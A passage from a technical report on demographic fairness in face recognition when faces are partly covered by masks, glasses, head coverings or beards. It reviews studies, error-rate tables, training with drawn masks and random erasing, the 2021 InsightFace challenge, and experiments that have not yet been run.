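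Older people wear glasses more often, so these raw rates mix several causes. Cook and colleagues separated them with a logistic model, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. For a person of average age and skin tone with neither glasses nor head covering, the predicted failure rate was 1.4%. A head covering raised it to 8.9% and glasses to 9.0%. Skin tone mattered about as much: the predicted rate was 8.0% for the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% for the lightest. Once the model included measured skin tone, adding self-reported race did not improve it.

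In the model, wearing a head covering multiplies the odds of failure by about 6.7. That gives a failure rate of about 3% for people with the lightest skin in the sample and about 37% for those with the darkest. The second figure is an extrapolation, because Cook and colleagues did not test whether skin tone and head coverings interact, and few volunteers had both very dark skin and a head covering. Still, the figures show why a covering that multiplies everyone's odds of failure equally does the most harm to people for whom the system already works badly.

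The cause was the second kiosk's old face detector, which came from OpenCV, a free and very popular image-processing library. When Cook and colleagues ran that detector on the first kiosk's pictures, it missed 8.4% of the faces, again more often when people had dark skin, glasses or head coverings. A neural-network detector that runs in the same library missed none. An operator can ask people to take off their glasses, but not everyone can remove a religious head covering, so replacing the detector is the better remedy.

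### Four groups with the same coverings

Software can put identical masks in identical positions on every face, which DHS could not do. Mamede and colleagues trained four networks on uncovered faces, one with 34 layers and one with 50 on each of two datasets, BUPT-Balancedface and BUPT-GlobalFace. They then tested the networks on RFW's 6,000 pairs of photographs per group, adding coverings to one photograph in each pair.

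The software located the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, then stretched and rotated a picture of a mask, sunglasses or a carnival mask to fit those five points. The lighter setting put one covering over the eyes, the upper face, the lower face or the top of the head. The heavier setting added one or two coverings. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for the 34-layer network trained on BUPT-Balancedface.

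| Group | No covering | One covering | One or two coverings |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 92.5 | 75.9 | 72.3 |
| Asian | 92.7 | 78.6 | 75.4 |
| Caucasian | 95.2 | 81.3 | 76.4 |
| Indian | 93.6 | 78.9 | 74.7 |

African faces lost the most accuracy in all four networks and both settings. In this network, they lost 20.2 points under the heavier coverings, while Caucasian faces lost 18.8. The gap between the two groups grew from 2.7 points to 5.4 with one covering, then narrowed to 4.1 with heavier ones. In the heavier setting, it also narrowed slightly with one other network but kept growing with the remaining two. Gaps must eventually close as coverings get larger, because accuracy for every group approaches the 50% expected from guessing.

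#### Fairer by one measure, less fair by another

Mamede and colleagues calculated seven fairness measures, five of which appear earlier in this report. Of the other two, the demographic parity difference is the largest gap between groups in the share of pairs that the system classifies as matches. The equalised odds difference is the largest gap between groups in either FMR or FNMR. The results for the same 34-layer network follow.

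| Measure | Perfect score | No covering | One covering | One or two coverings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0 | 1.07 | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FDR | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SER | 1 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| IR | 1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| GARBE | 0 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

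In all four networks, the four measures built on subtraction got worse and the three that behave like ratios got better. As in the invented example of good and poor photographs, the ratios improved only because every group's errors rose. Going from no coverings to the heavier ones raised this network's error rate from 4.8% to 23.6% on Caucasian pairs and from 7.5% to 27.7% on African pairs. The difference between the two rates grew from 2.7 to 4.1 points, while their ratio fell from 1.56 to 1.17.

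#### Which error widened the gap

Mamede and colleagues say coverings impair recognition of African faces mainly through false non-matches, but their own error rates indicate the opposite. The table compares African and Caucasian faces under the heavier coverings. Its last two columns give the Face Occlusion Impact Ratio (FOIR) for false non-matches, explained below.

| Network | FNMR, African | FNMR, Caucasian | FMR, African | FMR, Caucasian | FOIR, African | FOIR, Caucasian |
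|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 layers, Balancedface | 38% | 38% | 18% | 9% | 56.5% | 50.4% |
| 34 layers, GlobalFace | 38% | 38% | 16% | 6% | 55.7% | 52.5% |
| 50 layers, Balancedface | 37% | 35% | 19% | 9% | 54.6% | 52.2% |
| 50 layers, GlobalFace | 40% | 40% | 12% | 4% | 49.2% | 47.5% |

With the coverings, three of the four networks wrongly rejected African and Caucasian mated pairs equally often. African FNMR did rise more, as Mamede and colleagues write, but only by one to three points and from a slightly lower start. The remaining gap in accuracy comes from false matches, which were two to three times as common among African pairs. The FMR gap was already 4 to 6 points without the coverings and grew to between 8 and 10 with them.

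In the first network, the Indian group's FMR was even higher, at 20%, but its FNMR was only 30%. Its scores therefore ran high for both mated and non-mated pairs, and a stricter threshold for that group would lower its FMR but raise its FNMR. African faces did not have a similarly low FNMR, so a stricter threshold would push theirs above that of Caucasian faces. Black subjects faced the same problem in the test of the British police software.

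The false match rates should also be read with care. They rose for every group, whereas a mask on one photograph lowered them slightly in NIST's tests. The likely reason is the threshold, which Mamede and colleagues chose for accuracy and equality together. If they chose it again for each setting, the fall in mated scores would have lowered it, and more pairs of different people would have matched. A border gate would keep its threshold fixed, so the coverings would cause almost entirely false non-matches. An FMR of 9% or 18% is also thousands of times higher than would be acceptable at a gate, so these results are a poor guide to how the groups would compare at a realistic threshold.

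#### The Face Occlusion Impact Ratio

To find out whether the networks were reacting to the coverings, Mamede and colleagues used xSSAB, a method that estimates how much each pixel pushed the similarity score up or down. They called a pixel important if it pushed in the direction of the final decision with at least 60% of the strength of the strongest pixel. The ratio is then

FOIR = (important pixels on the covering) / (all important pixels)

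They calculated it only for wrong decisions. For wrongly rejected mated pairs, the average with one covering was between 42% and 48% for African faces, depending on the network, and between 38% and 42% for Caucasian faces. The heavier coverings raised both averages. African faces had the highest value in seven of the eight combinations of network and setting, and the differences between groups were statistically significant in all eight. For false matches, the values were lower, mostly between 20% and 30%, and did not differ significantly between groups.

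Mamede and colleagues take this as evidence that coverings contribute more to errors on African faces. But FOIR differs between groups for false non-matches, where African and Caucasian error rates are nearly equal. It shows no reliable difference for false matches, where the error rates differ most. Asian faces don't fit the explanation either, since with one covering they had the highest FNMR in both networks trained on BUPT-Balancedface and the lowest FOIR.

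The ratio also lacks a baseline. If a mask and sunglasses together hide half of a face, about half of any random set of the face's pixels would lie on them, so a value of 50% would not show that the network focused on the coverings. Comparisons between groups have the same problem if the software's coverings were larger on some faces than on others. Dividing FOIR by the share of the face that the covering hides would correct for this.

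### A fairness score that accuracy decides

Measures other than ratios also go wrong on masked faces. In *Fairness on Synthetic Visual and Thermal Mask Images*, Lai, Yanushkevich and Shmerko (2022) trained two small networks to identify which of 80 people was in a picture. They used ordinary photographs and thermal images, which record heat, with and without computer-drawn masks.

Masks cut the smaller network's recall (the share of each person's pictures that it assigned to the right person) from 83.0% to 53.9% on ordinary photographs and from 85.8% to 70.0% on thermal images. Without masks, recall was 83% for both men and women, but with masks it was 55.7% for men and 51.7% for women. Masked recall for the three ethnic groups, which the paper calls A, B and C, was 50.7%, 66.9% and 63.2%. Group B had only three people, so its result is weak evidence about other people. The larger network's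 recall was above 99.5% with or without masks, probably because its training and test pictures were similar frames from the same recordings.

The demographic parity difference for that nearly perfect network was 5.0 percentage points for age, 2.5 for gender and 3.75 for ethnicity. For random guessing, it was 1.59, 0.10 and 0.29. By this measure, guessing was much fairer than recognising people correctly.

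A perfect network gives the name of any one of the 45 men to 1 in 45 pictures of men and to no pictures of women, a difference of 1/45. For each of the 35 women the difference is 1/35. Averaged over all 80 people, that is (45/45 + 35/35)/80, or 2/80, which is 2.5%. The same calculation gives 4/80 for four age bands and 3/80 for three ethnic groups. All three match the published figures exactly. They depend on how many people and categories the test has, not on how the network treats them. The equalised odds difference is no more informative, since for both networks it equals recall to the last decimal.

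On these measures, masks made the smaller network fairer. Its gender figure on ordinary photographs fell from 2.33 to 2.04 because it recognised fewer people. Lai and colleagues conclude that fairness depends more on performance than on whether the images are synthetic, but their choice of measures made that conclusion almost inevitable. The recall figures for men and women are better evidence, though they come from only 80 people and one small network.

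### Commercial products and masked faces

Unlike these laboratory studies, *Mask-up* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2024) tested commercial systems. It audited four commercial services (Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Azure Face, Face++ and FaceX) and nine open-source networks. It used 14,722 masked images, made by drawing surgical, N95 and cloth masks on photographs from five public collections. Some of the cloth masks were the colour of light or dark skin.

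In the easier of the two tasks, a system compared a photograph with a masked copy of the same photograph. In the harder one, it compared a masked photograph with four others, two of the same person and two of other people of the same race and gender. The table gives the percentage of correct matches found with surgical masks on CelebSet, a set of pictures of 80 Black and White film stars.

| System | Masked copy of the same photograph | Different photographs of the same person |
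|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 99.4 | 92.3 |
| Microsoft Azure Face | 87.2 | 11.8 |
| Face++ | 51.5 | 5.0 |
| DLib (open source) | 98.8 | 75.6 |
| VGG-Face (open source) | 94.5 | 74.4 |
| ArcFace (open source) | 73.5 | 45.0 |

The column for copies overstates how well every system performs, because pose, light and expression are identical in both pictures. In the harder task, Azure found about one match in eight. Masks may not be the only cause of this low rate, since the photographs are small and vary widely, and the audit gives no results for the same searches without masks.

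Jaiswal and colleagues report very large gaps between groups, but they define a gap as the difference between the best and worst combinations of group and mask. ArcFace's 87-point gap on a set of US portraits is between Latino men in surgical masks and Black men in N95 masks, so it mixes the effect of the group with that of the mask. The largest gap in the harder task, 57 points for VGG-Face, is between White men in cloth masks and White women in surgical masks. Some gaps are between people in the same kind of mask. On the US portraits, Face++'s match rate was 57 points higher for White men in blue cloth masks than for Black men in the same masks. Amazon's service had no gap on those portraits and gaps of 4 and 6 points on two collections of lower-quality pictures.

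The audit counted only missed matches. In the harder task, a system was not penalized for also matching a stranger, so one that accepted everybody would have scored 100%. Jaiswal and colleagues used an 80% confidence level for three of the commercial services because police forces have used it, although Amazon's own documentation recommends 99%. The stricter setting would have lowered these success rates. The audit provides no evidence for any group about false matches, where NIST found the effect of two masks to be most severe.

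#### People doing the same task

Companies often recommend that a person check the software's matches, so Jaiswal and colleagues gave a similar task to 85 volunteers. Each volunteer saw 20 masked faces, each beside three unmasked ones, and rated how similar each unmasked face was to the masked one. One of the three showed the same person, and an answer counted as correct if the volunteer rated that face "very similar" or "same person". *Masked Face Recognition* (2021) had earlier compared software with about 12 human experts on real and simulated masks.

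The volunteers got an average of 8 of 20 right, or 40%. The 62 recruited online for 50 cents each averaged 6, and the 23 from the researchers' institution averaged 11. Success was highest for White men, at 42.6%, and lowest for women of both races, at 35.3%. With two minutes for the whole set, volunteers reached 13 faces on average and got 4 of them right.

Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that human review does not solve the problem, but their volunteers were not trained examiners. Most of the institutional group, whom the paper calls experts, had taken a course on AI ethics, which does not teach people to compare faces. The published results also do not include how often volunteers picked a stranger, the error that matters most when an officer checks a list of candidates. One finding partly supports human checks. The correlation between the images people got right and those the software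 got right was never above about 0.10, so people did about as well on the faces the software missed as on the others. Reviewers like these could therefore have caught some of the software's mistakes, but at a success rate of 40% they would have missed most.

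## Training on faces with masks or erased patches

Mamede and colleagues tested networks trained only on uncovered faces and found that coverings widened the accuracy gaps between groups. Developers can instead cover some of the training faces, usually by drawing a mask on the photograph or erasing a random rectangle from it. Training on masked faces reliably makes a network more accurate on them, but its effect on fairness is much less certain. In the few available comparisons, networks trained this way had slightly wider gaps between groups on bare faces, and nobody appears to have published the gaps on masked ones.

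### Drawing a mask on the photograph

Researchers add masks to face photographs by computer because photographs of the same people with and without real masks are scarce. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026), which merged three sources to obtain such pairs, calls them "exceedingly rare in the public domain".

The simplest programs work on the two-dimensional image. They find landmarks on the face, choose a mask template, fit it to the landmarks and paste it over the nose, mouth and chin. Mamede and colleagues used software of this kind on their test images. MaskTheFace, which Jaiswal and colleagues used for their audit, fits the template to the tilt of the head and six key features of the face.

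A flat template looks wrong on a turned head, so other programs work in three dimensions. *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that starts from a single photograph and estimates the shape of the face, the position of the camera, and a texture map, which is the surface of the face laid out flat. The program blends a random mask template into the texture map, wraps the map back around the 3D shape, and renders the face from the original camera position, so the mask follows the curve of the cheek.

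Both kinds of program leave the identity label unchanged, as brightness adjustments do, so the network has to learn to recognise the person from the eyes, brows and forehead.

The choice of mask templates affects what the network is trained on. *Boosting Fairness for Masked Face Recognition* (Yu, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool with white, blue, black and green masks. One setting picks white and blue 40% of the time each, and black and green 10% each. NIST found that black masks caused more false non-matches than white or light-blue ones for many algorithms, so this mix gives the network few examples of a difficult colour. *A realistic approach to generate masked faces* (2021) drew its masks with software for augmented-reality effects. *Two-Step Data Augmentation for Masked Face Detection and Recognition* (Yang, Bebis and Nicolescu, 2025) used a generative network to make pasted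 masks look more realistic.

These programs also fail on some faces. MaskTheFace could not process about 4% of the pictures in CelebSet and 28% of those that Jaiswal and colleagues took from FairFace. The FairFace pictures vary widely in lighting and angle. A developer would probably leave the failed pictures unmasked. If failures were more common in one group, as they were with the old face detector in the photo kiosk, the training data would include fewer masked faces from that group.

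### Erasing a rectangle

Random erasing needs no landmarks. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, introduced it for image recognition in general. For each training image, the program first decides whether to erase anything, with probability p. If it does, it draws an area S_e between 2% and 40% of the image area S, and an aspect ratio r_e (height divided by width) between 0.3 and 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The height and width of the rectangle follow:

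H_e = √(S_e · r_e),  W_e = √(S_e / r_e)

The program then picks a random point for the rectangle's top left corner. If the rectangle would stick out of the image, the program draws new values until it fits. Finally, the program gives every pixel in the rectangle a random value from 0 to 255, so the rectangle looks like television static.

If the program randomly picks an area of 20% and an aspect ratio of 2 for a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels, the rectangle is about 71 pixels high and 35 wide. It might cover an eye and a cheek in one training pass, and the mouth or a strip of background in the next.

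Zhong and colleagues tested these settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. With p at 0.5, an 18-layer network's error fell from 5.17% to 4.31%, and it stayed below 5.17% at every setting they tried. Filling the rectangle with random values or an average colour worked about equally well, and both beat black or white. Changing scattered pixels instead of a block did not help, probably because a network can easily guess an isolated pixel from its neighbours. Their other tests covered object detection and recognising pedestrians across cameras, but not face recognition or differences between demographic groups.

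*MaskOut* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) combines the two methods by filling a random rectangle, centred below the nose, with part of a mask template. Because every aligned face has its nose at the same height, the method needs no 3D model and adds almost no computing time.

#### Drawn masks make the gains look larger

The MaskOut experiments also compared drawn masks with real ones. The researchers trained a small network on each of two collections in three ways, with no masks, with 3D-drawn masks, and with MaskOut. They tested it on bare faces, on faces with masks drawn by the same 3D program, and on video frames of 246 volunteers in real masks. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the network classified correctly.

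| Training set | Masks in training | Bare faces | Drawn masks | Real masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | None | 98.7 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| CASIA-WebFace | 3D overlay | 98.6 | 97.9 | 90.3 |
| CASIA-WebFace | MaskOut | 98.6 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | None | 99.6 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 3D overlay | 99.4 | 98.7 | 92.5 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | MaskOut | 99.6 | 94.7 | 93.9 |

When the network was trained on CASIA-WebFace, adding 3D masks to the training images removed about 80% of the errors on drawn masks but only 15% of the errors on real ones. With the larger MS-Celeb-1M, adding them did not help on real masks at all. The network had apparently learned to handle the program's templates more than masks in general. Testing a remedy on photographs of each group with drawn masks could therefore make it look much more effective than it would be at an airport.

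### How many photographs to mask

Each masked photograph replaces one of a bare face, so training on more masks somewhat lowers accuracy on bare faces. Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off with a 100-layer network. The table shows the share of mated pairs that the network accepted, which is 100% minus the FNMR. The threshold allowed a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for masked faces and 1 in a million for bare ones, so the two columns are not comparable.

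| Share of training images with a mask | Masked faces accepted | Bare faces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.1% | 84.3% |
| 10% | 73.2% | 83.0% |
| 15% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| 30% | 81.1% | 79.3% |

Raising the share of masked faces in the training set from zero to 20% improved results on masked faces by 10.9 points and worsened them on bare faces by 2.2. Raising it from 20% to 30% added only 1.1 points on masked faces and lost another 2.8 on bare ones. Other teams settled on similar shares. In *Balanced Masked and Standard Face Recognition* (2021), Qi, Hu and colleagues capped masked faces at 10% of the training set. In *Towards Large-scale Masked Face Recognition* (2023), Zhang, Ma and colleagues tried 10%, 15% and 20% and chose 15%, which gave the lowest error on masked faces, though the error on bare faces was lower at 10%.

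*Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found gains, in networks trained for airport security checks with masks on 15% of the faces. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a 100-layer network's accuracy on masked faces rose from 80.9% to 90.1%, and a 50-layer network's rose from 72.6% to 84.8%. Each lost less than 0.2 points on unmasked faces. The training and test faces came from the same collection, apparently with masks drawn in the same way, so the gain on real passengers may be smaller. The paper does not report results by demographic group.

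### Losses that tie the masked face to the bare one

A margin loss such as ArcFace never compares a person's masked and bare photographs directly. It pulls each towards the person's centre, and the two can still end up some distance apart on different sides of it. Several teams therefore added a second term to the loss. If a is the embedding of a bare face and a_m the embedding of the same person in a mask, a simple pairwise version is

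L = L_ArcFace + w · [1 − cos(a, a_m)]

where w sets the weight of the second term. The term is zero when the two embeddings point the same way. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Representation Consistency With Pairwise Loss for Masked Face Recognition*, combined ArcFace with a pairwise loss and were in second place in the 2021 challenge when they published.

A pairwise term alone could be satisfied by making all masked faces similar to everything. A triplet loss guards against this by bringing in b, the embedding of a stranger:

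L = max(0, d(a_m, a) − d(a_m, b) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. If m is 0.3, and a masked face lies 0.9 from the same person's bare face and 1.0 from the stranger's, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero only when the stranger's face is at least 0.3 farther away than the person's own bare face. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2026 airport study that Fadi Boutros and colleagues developed a variant, the self-restrained triplet loss, to bring masked and bare embeddings of the same person closer together.

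Yu and colleagues report that Mengyue Geng and colleagues gave each person two centres, one for bare faces and one for masked faces. The loss pulls masked photographs towards the person's bare centre and bare photographs towards the masked one. Deng and colleagues mention another approach, which trains the network to predict both who the person is and whether they are wearing a mask.

None of these losses takes account of demographic groups. They bring masked and unmasked photographs of the same person closer together, so they should mainly reduce false non-matches. They do less to prevent false matches between masked strangers, which depend on how well the network separates people by the upper face.

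### The case for fairer results, and the case against

Hiding parts of the face during training may reduce bias because networks can depend heavily on small regions. In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025), black patches over the most relevant 1% of pixels significantly lowered similarity scores, and patches calculated for one network also worked on others. Suppose a network trained mostly on Caucasian faces relies on a region that varies a lot among Caucasian people and less among another group. The network will then score different people in the second group as too similar. If training hides that region often enough, the network has to learn differences elsewhere in the face, and the second group should benefit most.

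A simpler reason applies only to masked faces. In the invented example, a mask raised the FNMR to 15.9% for group A and 6.7% for group B. If training on masks halved the drop in mated scores, the rates would fall to 2.3% and 0.6%. The gap would shrink from about 9 percentage points to under 2, even though the training did nothing specific for group A. The ratio between the groups would grow from 2.4 to 3.7, but far fewer people would be wrongly rejected.

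The first argument fits random erasing better than mask overlay. Erasing can hide any part of the face, including the eyes. A drawn mask always hides the lower face, so it shifts the network's reliance to the eye region instead of spreading it across the face. Jaiswal and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that most influenced one network's embeddings. When the network matched a masked face correctly, the important regions in the masked and unmasked pictures overlapped around the eyes. When it failed, the mask had covered or displaced the regions that might have overlapped, such as the bridge of the nose.

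The eye region may not distinguish people equally well in every group. Yu and colleagues argue that the nose and mouth matter more for recognising Asian faces, so masks would reduce accuracy most for Asian people. They cite earlier work for this claim but do not test it themselves, because they do not divide their masked test faces by group.

Drawing masks on training photographs also leaves the demographic mix unchanged. According to Yu and colleagues, MS1M, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that they used for training, is 76.3% Caucasian and 6.6% Asian. If a program masks a fifth of the photographs at random, the masked ones will still include between 11 and 12 Caucasian faces for every Asian one. The network trains on more varied images of the same few Asian people but sees no new ones. Covering a region of the face also does not always reduce an accuracy gap that seems tied to that region.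 In *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024), covering the beard area with random pixels during training did not significantly reduce the gap between bearded and clean-shaven faces.

### The InsightFace challenge of 2021

The largest public test of these methods was a competition at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2021. InsightFace, an open-source face recognition project, ran one of its two tracks. Deng and colleagues, who organised that track, collected three private sets of images of non-celebrities to test the same models on masked faces and on several racial groups.

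The masked set had one masked and two bare photographs of each of 6,964 people. The multi-racial set had 1.6 million photographs of 242,143 people in four groups: African, Caucasian, South Asian and East Asian. A third set covered children aged 2 to 16. Teams uploaded their networks to a server, which returned the scores. The ranking weighted the masked set at 25% and the multi-racial set at 75%, so a team could not win by giving up accuracy on bare faces.

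In two sub-tracks, all teams trained on the same photographs, either MS1M (5.1 million images of 93,000 people) or Glint360K (17 million of 360,000). They could draw masks on the photographs if others could reproduce the method, but they could not add outside data. The organisers also limited how long a network could take per image. By mid-August 2021 the two sub-tracks had received 123 and 69 valid entries. A third sub-track set no limit on the training data.

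Leading teams commonly overlaid masks on training faces. *Towards Mask-Robust Face Recognition* (Feng and colleagues, 2021) ranked third on MS1M when it was published. Its method blends masks into the texture map and uses a loss that adjusts for difficult faces and for people with few photographs. Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company SenseTime had the winning unrestricted entry. They trained on 42 million photographs of 2 million people, drew masks of random styles on 15% of them, and finished with three passes in which a third of the faces had masks.

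The table gives the share of mated pairs accepted. The first four rows are the organisers' own 100-layer networks, trained with and without masks on 10% of the faces. The fifth and sixth rows are the leading entries in August 2021, and the last row is the final unrestricted winner.

| Network | Masked | African | Caucasian | South Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS1M, no masks | 69.1 | 81.1 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 62.2 |
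| MS1M, 10% masks | 77.3 | 80.2 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 61.4 |
| Glint360K, no masks | 75.6 | 89.5 | 94.3 | 93.4 | 72.5 |
| Glint360K, 10% masks | 83.7 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 71.1 |
| Leading MS1M entry | 84.2 | 88.3 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 72.6 |
| Leading Glint360K entry | 89.0 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 78.0 |
| Unrestricted winner | 94.7 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 92.3 |

East Asian faces had the lowest acceptance in every row. The gap between them and Caucasian faces fell from 26.8 points in the first network to 6.8 in the winner, but the ratio of rejected East Asian mated pairs to rejected Caucasian ones rose from 3.4 to 8.5. The narrower gap in points can't be attributed to the masks, because the winner also used a different network and eight times as many photographs as MS1M.

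These figures also don't show the effect of a shared threshold. The organisers must have set a separate threshold for each group, at an FMR of 1 in a million. If one threshold had applied to everyone, the acceptance rate for all four groups together would equal the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's number of mated pairs. For the first network that average is 81.1%, but the organisers report 84.3%. East Asian faces probably have a low acceptance rate because the network gives pairs of strangers in that group higher similarity scores, so the group needs a stricter threshold, which rejects more genuine pairs. With one shared threshold, part of the same gap would appear as false matches.

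### What the added masks did to the gap

The organisers' four networks form two controlled comparisons, because masks were the only stated difference within each pair. Yu and colleagues, who entered the challenge, provide two more, with masks on 20% of the faces. In one, they also rebalanced the training set by showing the network photographs of under-represented groups more often. The table gives the gap between Caucasian and East Asian acceptance rates on bare faces, in percentage points.

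| Training set | Masked faces accepted, without and with masks in training | Gap without masks | Gap with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS1M, organisers | 69.1% → 77.3% | 26.8 | 27.3 |
| Glint360K, organisers | 75.6% → 83.7% | 21.8 | 22.9 |
| MS1M, Yu and colleagues | 69.1% → 80.0% | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| MS1M rebalanced, Yu and colleagues | 70.2% → 79.1% | 14.0 | 15.4 |

Masks widened the gap in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The gap between Caucasian and African faces also widened in both of the organisers' comparisons, by 0.5 and 0.3 points. Most groups have about a million mated pairs or more, so the random choice of test pairs cannot explain these changes. Chance in training could explain some of them, because the papers report only one figure for each network, and two networks trained in the same way rarely get identical scores. The four comparisons also share one test set, and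 three share the same training photographs, so they are not fully independent.

Adding masks in training hardly changed the ratios between groups' error rates. In the organisers' MS1M networks, East Asian mated pairs were rejected 3.4 times as often as Caucasian pairs both with and without masks, and in the Glint360K networks the ratio stayed at 4.8. Masks raised each group's false non-match rate by 2% to 8% of its previous value. The increase in percentage points was larger for East Asian and African people because their rates were already higher. Training with masks most likely makes the network slightly worse on bare faces for everyone, without affecting any one group disproportionately.

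Rebalancing had a much larger effect than masks. Without masks, it cut Yu and colleagues' gap from 27.2 to 14.0 points. It raised East Asian acceptance from 62.2% to 74.0%, but lowered Caucasian acceptance from 89.0% to 86.1%. Their final system combined masks, rebalancing and a modified loss. The loss stops pushing a face away from another person's centre once the two are about 68 degrees apart, on the grounds that some strangers look alike. The system accepted 83.3% of masked pairs and had a gap of 12.2 points. They measured all of these gaps on unmasked faces, although the paper's title refers to fairness for masked faces.

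### The experiment nobody has run

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a network both with and without masked faces and reported the gaps between demographic groups on masked and unmasked faces. The 2026 airport study compared the two kinds of training but did not break down the results by group. The studies by Lai and colleagues and by Mamede and colleagues compared groups on masked faces but did not compare training with and without masks.

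The organisers of the 2021 challenge, which continues as InsightFace's open benchmark *MFR Ongoing*, could provide the quickest partial answer by labelling the 6,964 people in the masked set by demographic group. This would give the first measurements of demographic gaps on masked faces, for hundreds of networks at once. If the groups were equal in size, each would have about 3,500 mated pairs, and the standard error of each acceptance rate would be around 0.6 points, small enough to detect a gap of a few points.

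A full experiment would train one network design on the same photographs in three ways: without coverings, with drawn masks, and with random erasing. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance, and repeating them all on a demographically balanced training set would separate the effect of masks from that of the demographic mix. Testing would require photographs of volunteers from each group with and without real masks. In *FaceOcc*, Yin and Chen (2022) collected more than 3,000 real coverings, including scarves, hands and microphones, to train software that finds the visible skin in a photograph. These could be used to extend the experiment beyond masks.

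The researchers would set one match threshold using unmasked faces, as an airport does, and keep it for every test. They would then report each group's false match rate and false non-match rate for pairs of photos in which neither, one or both faces are masked. The pairs with two masks would best show whether the eye region distinguishes people less well in some groups. If it does, those groups would have more false matches between masked strangers, even if the training had greatly reduced their false non-matches.

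## Training on faces with altered beards

Beards matter for fairness because men in different groups wear them in different proportions, and almost no women have them. Researchers have run the kind of controlled test on beards that is missing for masks. In *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, Kagan Ozturk, Haiyu Wu and Kevin Bowyer of the University of Notre Dame varied the share of bearded men in the training photographs, then altered the photographs by either copying beards onto clean-shaven faces or covering the beard area with random pixels.

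### How a beard changes the score

A beard hides the chin and jaw much as a mask does. Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, point out that a border officer can ask a traveller to remove a mask but not to shave. They trained a program to mark the beard pixels in a photograph and used it to sort pairs of MORPH mugshots by beard size. For each race, they chose a threshold that gave an overall FMR of 1 in 10,000, then applied it to a different set of people. The table gives false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

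| Photographs of two different men | African-American | Caucasian |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 25.5 | 12.8 |
| One clean-shaven, one with a large beard | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Both with a very large beard | 36.1 | 100.1 |

The FMR varies with facial hair, 11-fold among African-American men and 26-fold among Caucasian men. As with masks, the network scores two strangers as more similar when both have full beards, while a beard on only one of them makes them easier to tell apart. Mated scores also fall when only one photograph shows a beard, averaging 0.67 for Caucasian men, compared with 0.74 when both photographs show a very large beard. A man who grows a beard after his passport photograph is therefore more likely to be rejected.

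*An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that deep networks could handle most variation in facial hair. Its photographs, unlike MORPH mugshots, also varied in pose and lighting, which may have obscured the effect of beards.

Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer used d-prime to measure the separation between mated and non-mated scores, where higher is better. They counted a man as bearded if he had both a beard and a moustache longer than stubble. With a network trained on 12 million photographs, d-prime was highest, at 11.01, for African-American men bearded in both pictures, and lowest, at 7.95, for Caucasian men bearded in only one. With 120,000 training photographs, including beards in half of the men's pictures, the same two figures were 6.00 and 5.00. The gap was 1.00 with the smaller training set and 3.06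 with the larger one.

That does not mean the gap in errors grew. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and each kind of pair has its own threshold at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a d-prime of 5 gives an FNMR of 10%, 6 gives 1.1%, and 7.95 gives about 1 missed pair in 86,000. Real scores have fatter tails than bell curves, but the larger networks probably make far fewer errors on every kind of pair. The paper shows that beards still shift the scores of large networks, but it gives no error rates, so it does not show how many people this affects.

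### A training set that varies only the beards

Ordinary training sets contain different people, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of beards. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer therefore searched WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million web photographs, for men who appeared both with and without a beard, and found 5,000 with at least 12 pictures of each kind. They varied only the men's beards between training sets, each of which had 12 pictures of each man and the same 60,000 pictures of 5,000 women, for a total of 120,000 images of 10,000 people.

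They varied the share of bearded pictures in two ways. In 11 mixtures, each man was either bearded in all his pictures or clean-shaven in all of them, and the number of bearded men rose from 0 to 5,000 in steps of 500. In 13 mixtures, every man had 12 pictures, and the number showing him bearded was the same for all men, from 0 to 12. They trained a 50-layer network with the AdaFace loss five times on each mixture, drawing a new random selection of men or pictures each time where the mixture allowed it.

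Networks did better when each man appeared both with and without a beard, probably because they then learn that the beard does not identify him. If he is always bearded in training, the network can use the beard to identify him. Accuracy was generally highest when between 30% and 70% of the men's pictures showed a beard, but no mixture greatly changed the gaps between kinds of image pair.

### Pasting a beard onto a clean-shaven face

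Collecting 12 pictures of each kind for every man is rarely practical, so the researchers also tried to make the bearded pictures by computer. They started from the set with no beards at all. For each photograph, the training program decides with probability p whether to alter it. If it does, it takes the following steps:

1. It picks one of 2,500 CASIA-WebFace photographs in which the beard covers more than 15% of the picture, and marks the beard with the segmentation program.
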